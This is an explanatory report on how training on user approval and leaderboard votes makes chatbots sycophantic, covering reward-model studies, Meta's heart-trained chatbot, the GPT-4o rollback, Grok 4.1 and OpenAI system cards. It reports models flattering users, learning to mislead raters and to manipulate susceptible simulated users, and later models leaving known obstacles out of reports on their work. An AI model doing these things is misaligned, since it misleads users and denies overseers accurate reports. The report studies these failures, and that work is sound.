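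Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward, and more truthful on the rest. Training on such a reward could therefore improve honesty on most questions while making it worse on a large minority.

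The quality of the corrections in the training data matters too. A Bradley–Terry reward model works with log-odds, so lopsided votes have a large effect. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, very persuasive one 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet the reward model gives the corrections a higher average score than the agreeing answer.

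Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer only implicitly accepts a false premise.

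### Do people's ratings favor agreement?

The first large analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), covers models that are long obsolete. It examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of crowd workers' choices collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which one the worker had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

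Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

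During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N selection with another version of Claude, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were not its only source.

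A model can flatter a user without saying anything false. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as excessively protecting a user's self-image, for example by validating what the user did or avoiding clear advice. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,027 requests for advice and compared the models' answers with ones people wrote.

| Behavior in answers to requests for advice | Models | People |
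|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models' answers reflected gentler norms than the human ones. They took conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. On average, the models told each side that it was not at fault in 48% of the conflicts, which a consistent moral view, however gentle, would not produce.

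The researchers also looked for these behaviors in datasets that developers use for preference training. In answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of preferred answers validated the user and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of rejected answers. In the HH-RLHF dataset, the gaps were 1 percentage point for validation and 6 for indirectness. Preferred answers did not accept the user's framing significantly more often than rejected ones in either case, even though the models accepted it far more often than people did.

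A gap of a few points in the ratings could grow into a much larger one in behavior through the amplification described above, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this by training a model on these datasets. They did show that preference training can reduce validation, by training a small Llama model to prefer it only where people had offered it. The model's validation rate on advice fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Similar training did little to stop models from accepting a user's framing.

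But agreement is often the right response, and these counts of preferred answers don't separate deserved validation from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tried to separate them by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

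| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fairly describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries, but not Arena's votes, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. Arena's overall gap also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while HH-RLHF's fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

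Arena's voters typically judge answers to their own prompts, which may explain part of this. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to test this. If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings are especially prone to this bias, since they always come from the person who asked.

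Replacing people with an LLM judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions. Adding a profile of the user just before the question, with no further training, had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models.

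People may rate flattering advice highly and still be worse off for it. Cheng and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study, also led by Cheng, which found that validation from a chatbot made people less likely to take responsibility for their actions and apologize to others, and that users often prefer sycophantic models. A thumbs-up records how the user felt on receiving the advice, before it could affect how they treated other people.

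### Meta trains on hearts

Most of these studies infer what training on approval would do, but Meta tried it on its own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a message from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart (a "Love reaction"). Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week.

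The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
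| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both versions trained on hearts scored lower on safety than the baseline. These results contradict the paper's claim that the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

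Training on user approval can reinforce behavior that merely coincides with approval. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the model say goodbye more often. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

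Answer length, by contrast, changed by no more than 2%. Han and colleagues knew that reward models often favor long answers and had checked theirs for that bias in advance, but they had not anticipated the farewells. Even when a company guards against the biases it knows about, training will also reinforce others.

Predicted hearts were also a poor guide to truth and safety. The reward model was bad at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom reward them. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly. To counter these problems, the researchers relied mainly on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with its own set of prompts, along with the usual drift penalty. They also tried several weights on hearts and judged that a lower weight gave a better balance. They suggested counting predicted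 hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, but left that for future work.

### Clicks in a smaller role

Meta gave clicks less influence over the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of this model. Models that predicted users' reactions seemed promising at first, because their scores tended to agree with those of the main reward model, but the team found them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning for four reasons.

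- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click only on the final answer, which teaches the predictor to favor long answers over questions.
- They tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025.
- The ratio of positive to negative clicks differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can exploit this by recognizing the activity without judging the answer.
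- A click may reflect the mood of the earlier conversation more than the quality of the latest message.

The team kept two of the predictors, one for thumbs-up and one for whether the user would continue the conversation, but used them only to help choose training examples. The main reward came from the choices of trained annotators. Meta could instruct these annotators and filter their data for differences in length and emoji.

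Annotators' choices did not prevent every failure. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When Meta tested that version on the public, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the number of users who engaged at all hardly changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward kinds of answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the reward no longer reflects what users want.

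Using annotators gave Meta cleaner data, but the goal was still engagement. The annotators compared answers by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each version largely by how much people used it. Neither method measures whether a conversation helped the user. Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% among active users.

### Does approval training teach models to mislead?

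A 2024 experiment suggested that training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. People approved of the models' work more often after the training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers.

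| Wrong answers that people judged correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. The training setup had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to identify the correct answer. A model that can't find the right answer can still raise its reward by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

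Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment based on Arena votes. The misleading behavior disappeared when they used a newer Llama model and made some minor fixes. After they also corrected the main bugs, training appeared to make the model's answers much more accurate. They did not rerun the other two experiments, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the corrected result suggests that this incentive is weaker when a model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

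*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

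Simulated users are a limited substitute for real ones, and the study doesn't show that any released chatbot does this. But it does show a weakness in judging a model by its average rating. If manipulation raised approval among 2% of users from 50% to 90% and nothing changed for the rest, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement to a company running an A/B test.

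### Who clicks and who doesn't

Most users never rate an answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with users 10 to 30 times as likely to respond to some groups of prompts as to others. Dissatisfied users may also be more likely to leave a rating. In the paper's simulation, users are satisfied with 62.5% of answers, but for some groups of prompts, dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If the tenfold difference applied to every group, only 14% of ratings would be positive.

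Part of this bias is correctable. A company can estimate satisfaction separately for each group of prompts, then weight each group by its share of all conversations:

overall satisfaction = π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + …

where π is a group's share of conversations and q is the estimated satisfaction within it. Imagine that coding makes up 80% of conversations and companionship 20%, but companionship users click ten times as often. They would then supply 71% of the ratings. If 90% of them are satisfied and only 60% of coders are, the raw ratings suggest 81% satisfaction, while the weighted figure is 66%.

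This correction works only if, within each group, the people who click resemble those who don't, and a group with few ratings can make the estimate unreliable. The simulation also assumes that every click accurately reflects whether the user was satisfied. Even a perfect correction would show only what all users would have clicked, so it can't fix the problem of users rewarding a false but reassuring answer.

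A/B tests are less vulnerable to this problem. If the same kinds of people click in both groups, the bias affects both versions similarly and the comparison can still be sound. The comparison becomes unreliable when a new version changes who clicks, for instance by ending more conversations on a warm note that prompts contented users to leave a heart. A reward model lacks this protection because it learns directly from whoever clicked.

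### What user feedback adds

Despite these faults, user feedback covers what a panel of experts can't. It comes from the tasks people bring to a chatbot, in their own words and languages, and in far greater numbers than any panel could review. Even at Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a million messages yield about a thousand reactions.

Those reactions help a company predict how the public will respond to a new version. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of their chatbot, none trained on hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The researchers recommend using these predictions to screen new versions, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score mainly reflects a positive tone.

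Users' conversations are useful for training even when users give no explicit feedback. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from older versions. Engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the first model. Live conversations also revealed that the chatbot often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, a problem that English-speaking experts could have reviewed answers for months without seeing. The team built training examples from these failures and cut the error rate on a difficult test from 75% to 1.5%.

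## What happened when user approval decided a release?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, mainly because users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some in-house testers had doubts, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. That November, xAI released a version of Grok that users clearly preferred to the previous one, although xAI's own tests showed it was more likely to go along with users' mistakes. Many users objected to OpenAI's less sycophantic GPT-5, and the company brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI now tests for emotional harm before a release, but a worse score doesn't always prevent the release.

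### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been revising GPT-4o's personality every few months since its launch in May 2024. The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose this version. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then tested those with some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

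HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI describes the decision that followed as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of some testers. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and a week later it said this was "the wrong call".

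The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about unearned flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

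That earlier version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore left a milder form of the sycophancy in place.

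### Did the thumbs reward cause it?

OpenAI's explanation mixes events that it witnessed with guesses about their cause, which it labeled an early assessment.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI states it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Fact |
| Offline tests and A/B results looked good | Fact |
| No release test measured sycophancy | Fact |
| Some testers thought the model felt slightly off | Fact |
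| The changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | Belief |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift toward agreement | Likely |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could test this explanation by training HH again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models. Its post-mortem reports no such experiment, and neither does its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause, writing that teams examining HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they don't describe an experiment either. The explanation is plausible, since Meta's chatbot also changed its manner when Meta rewarded it for hearts, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the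 flattery came from the thumbs reward rather than the other changes.

The accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion was not included in the formal test reports. But if the channel existed before the launch, as the article's order of events suggests, the people deciding on the release had access to a much clearer objection than a feeling that something was slightly off.

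Even without a warning from testers, OpenAI had reasons to look for sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts OpenAI's lack of such a test with its public promise of "rigorous measurement" and argues that the company released the update too early.

### Why the A/B test looked good

The A/B test may have correctly measured whether users liked the answers and came back. But OpenAI later acknowledged that the test lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

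OpenAI had some evidence that frequent use was not a sign of benefit. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. But it does mean that a higher rate of daily return, one of HH's main advantages, could be a good or a bad sign.

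As the study of simulated users suggested, a good average rating can also hide harm to a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000, that would be about seven people, too few to noticeably change the average. Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, it would be 560,000.

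The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it could not have caused crises that developed over weeks or months, and case reports don't establish that a chatbot caused any of them. But many of these conversations took place while GG was the default, and they involved the kind of validation that testers had objected to in HH.

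User feedback also helped reverse the launch. OpenAI says it monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend before concluding that the model's behavior was unacceptable. The people who complained online were not a random sample, so their anger doesn't prove that most users disliked HH. But people who complain give a reason, and often a screenshot that others can judge. The exchange about soggy cereal revealed a fault that hadn't shown up in thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

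### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to formally treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative evidence, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, Model Behavior's objections could have stopped HH. OpenAI also said it would:

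- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- improve its offline tests and A/B experiments
- measure more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

In its first statement, OpenAI had also committed to giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to letting them choose among several default personalities.

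Some of this is easy to confirm. OpenAI published a sycophancy score for its next major model, GPT-5, and by October 2025 users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The promise about blocking is much harder to check, because a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. The best public evidence comes from launches where OpenAI's own measurements disagreed, as they did for one of its updates in August 2026.

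### Grok 4.1: more popular and more sycophantic

xAI tested Grok 4.1 on the public before announcing it. From November 1 to 14, 2025, the company sent a growing share of its traffic to early builds of the model and asked users to compare answers without knowing which version had written them. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 106 points, assuming the figure leaves out ties. Arena's voters agreed. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, called Thinking, took first place with 1,483 points, and the version that answers immediately came second with 1,465. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

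xAI released the model on November 17. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, contains less flattering results.

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MASK dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy test comes from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. A user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user might ask which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and suggest nitrogen when the answer is hydrogen. The sycophancy rate is how often the model agrees with the wrong answer. Grok 4 agreed 7% of the time, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 agreed about three times as often. xAI doesn't give the number of questions, but an increase of 12 points would exceed the margin of error even if there were only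 100.

The test's questions have correct answers, so it misses the social sycophancy described earlier, such as praise for a bad business plan. HH's best-known failures were of this kind.

MASK measures whether a model says things it doesn't believe. Each of its 1,000 questions pressures the model to lie, for instance by asking it to write on behalf of a company that wants to hide a product defect. The testers then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers. A response counts as a lie only if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, so honest mistakes don't count.

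The evidence for an increase in dishonesty is weaker. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly 4 percentage points. The Thinking version's 6-point increase exceeds that, but the other version's 3-point increase could be due to chance.

xAI writes in the card that training Grok 4.1 to be honest reduced its lying, and that training it to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy. Both statements can be true even though the scores are worse than Grok 4's. The training may have improved an earlier build of Grok 4.1 that was worse still, but the card has no results for such a build.

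Too much changed at once to conclude that xAI made Grok sycophantic by training it to please people, although the order of events fits that explanation. xAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, but it also changed other parts of the training and tested the model with the system prompt from its live product. A friendlier prompt could make a model more agreeable without any training.

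It is also unclear how much of the reward came from users. xAI says it developed ways to use advanced reasoning models to judge style and personality. The card also lists human feedback among the training methods but doesn't specify how much it contributed. If the new reward did cause the sycophancy, the AI judges' ratings may be more responsible than users' votes. xAI could test whether the reward was the cause by training two models from the same starting point, one with the style and personality rewards and one without, and giving both the same system prompt and sycophancy test.

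Users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for its warmer tone or better writing, so the votes don't show that they wanted a sycophantic model. Although the model became easier to mislead, xAI reports that it made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model when both answered users' questions with web search. xAI had both the votes and the sycophancy scores when it published, but it released the model without explaining why the higher sycophancy rate was acceptable.

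### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that, on test prompts designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o.

Outside specialists also considered GPT-5 safer. That October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. Its main weakness was failing to detect harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation.

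Many users disliked GPT-5. They called it colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The people who complained may have missed GPT-4o's warm manner without wanting its flattery or bad advice, since a chatbot can be warm and still tell someone that a plan won't work. OpenAI's selectable personalities apply this distinction, in principle letting users change the tone without changing how readily the model agrees with them. But tone and agreement probably don't separate so neatly in practice, because when Meta rewarded its chatbot for hearts, it became both more cheerful and less helpful.

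In September 2025 OpenAI limited users' choice of model by introducing a system that detects emotionally sensitive conversations and switches them to GPT-5-thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that the switch happens automatically in the middle of a chat. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get a different model in the conversations where they most valued GPT-4o's warmth.

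Commercial pressure worked against the safer version of the chatbot. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo listed a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend.

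GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That would be 800,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or fewer if it refers to those who use ChatGPT on a given day.

That percentage understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because the model was no longer the default and users without a subscription couldn't select it. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the remaining users cared. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them were trying to recreate the model for themselves. Someone who tries to rebuild a discontinued chatbot has a far stronger preference than someone who accepts whichever model appears on the screen, but the percentage counts each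 as one user.

Strong attachment to GPT-4o may mean that it met a need GPT-5 did not, or that some people had come to depend on it in a way that was bad for them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people. Usage figures can't distinguish a healthy attachment from a harmful one, so OpenAI began testing for emotional dependence directly.

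### Testing for emotional reliance

OpenAI calls the problem emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. On October 3, 2025, the company updated its default model to better handle conversations involving emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also created new sets of test prompts for emotional reliance and other mental health problems. Language models grade the answers against the company's policies, so user satisfaction doesn't affect the score.

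According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI said that handling emotional reliance well would be a standard expectation for future models. Tests of this became routine. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) describes them as part of the next release, and they appear throughout 2026 in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

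The tests have become more demanding. Early versions scored a single response in a fixed conversation. Now a simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes and tries to draw it into unsafe behavior over many turns. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that stay within policy. This can detect a model that responds safely at first but becomes less safe as the conversation continues, the weakness Vasan had noticed in GPT-5.

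### When OpenAI's tests disagreed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for a ChatGPT update released on August 6, 2026, compares two new models, Sol and Luna, with the previous default.

| Messages within policy | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

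On the self-harm test, the share of Sol's messages that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI describes this increase as statistically significant and Sol's other results as largely comparable. It released the model, noting that undesirable responses had not increased in any of the three areas when it tested the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

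As in April 2025, OpenAI gave evidence from live users more weight than a warning from inside the company. But the evidence was better this time, because OpenAI had looked for harmful responses in the live test, whereas in 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model. The offline test is also deliberately difficult, so its failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use, and Sol still scored better on self-harm than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant in use in May (85.2%).

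But live tests are a weak check on rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves self-harm, and a new model raises the share of bad responses in those conversations from 1% to 3%. In 100,000 conversations, the old model would produce about one such response and the new model about three. A company could easily see no increase even though the risk had tripled. OpenAI's card doesn't give the size of its online experiment, so readers can't judge how reassuring the result was.

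OpenAI also released GPT-Live-1, a new voice model, despite mixed results. OpenAI reported that on prompts older voice models had handled badly, the model's score for self-harm rose from 0.89 to 0.96, while its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. These decisions may have been reasonable, since a model can be safer overall and worse on one measure, but they show that a lower score on emotional reliance or self-harm doesn't automatically block a release.

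### What the GPT-6 cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as the models they replaced. In October, OpenAI added another test, MentalHealthBench, which appears in both its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

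The Astra card has no section on sycophancy, even though OpenAI promised in 2025 to make checks for it part of its release process. The company may still test for it internally. The published tests of emotional reliance are no substitute, because a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without making anyone dependent on the chatbot. The closest published results concern whether the model is honest about its own work, such as whether it admits that its search tool is broken.

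The card also has no section on how much users like the model, so outsiders can't compare its popularity with its safety scores, as they could with Grok 4.1. OpenAI still promotes the models' manner. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists "collaboration style" among their improvements, alongside factuality and coding. The August update shows that OpenAI also still experiments on live traffic.

One test in the card uses feedback from users to find errors, but doesn't use their approval to judge whether the model's answers are correct. OpenAI collects conversations in which people reported a factual error, has the new model answer the same prompts, and checks whether it repeats that error or makes another. In the August card, a language model with web access did the checking. The method can't find errors that nobody noticed, so a falsely reassuring answer about ibuprofen would probably never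 enter the test.

The only tests that the Astra card explicitly calls "blocking" are alignment tests that apply before OpenAI's own staff can use such models widely. OpenAI introduced these tests because Astra can act autonomously and break into computer systems. The card's alignment results cover matters such as evading restrictions and misreporting completed work. For emotional reliance, the card gives scores but no required minimum.

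OpenAI's next release again came with a known decline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company reports that its November models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Users' ratings are unlikely to correct this, because a report that leaves out the obstacles looks more successful than one that lists them.

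Outside testers have judged ChatGPT more harshly than OpenAI's own scores would suggest. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising less "friend"-like behavior and alerts to parents about dangerous chats. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" based on more than 4,000 prompts tried before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI's scores for teenage users cover only what the model writes, so they would not have revealed the missing alerts.

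## Can a company tune a model to a public leaderboard?

A company can raise a model's rank on Arena without making the model more accurate or safer. It can test many versions and publish only the best score, or train on the prompts and votes it collects there. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized to win votes, then released a different version. A company that tests dozens of equally good versions probably gains 10 to 25 points from luck alone. New votes gradually remove that gain, but not the gain from fitting a model to what Arena's visitors ask and like.

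### How votes reach people who never vote

A developer can test several codenamed versions of a model on Arena and release the one voters prefer, so Arena's voters can affect the answers a chatbot gives to people who have never heard of the site. LMArena has written that these tests help companies "learn about what to release publicly". A codenamed version joins the public ranking only if the company releases it and it meets Arena's rules, so the public may never learn how the rejected versions scored.

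A high rank is also advertising. xAI cited Grok 4.1's first place on Arena when it announced the model. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) notes that Google's chief scientist cited a strong Arena result to declare a new model a success. A business that picks a model by its rank gives its own customers the behavior that Arena voters preferred.

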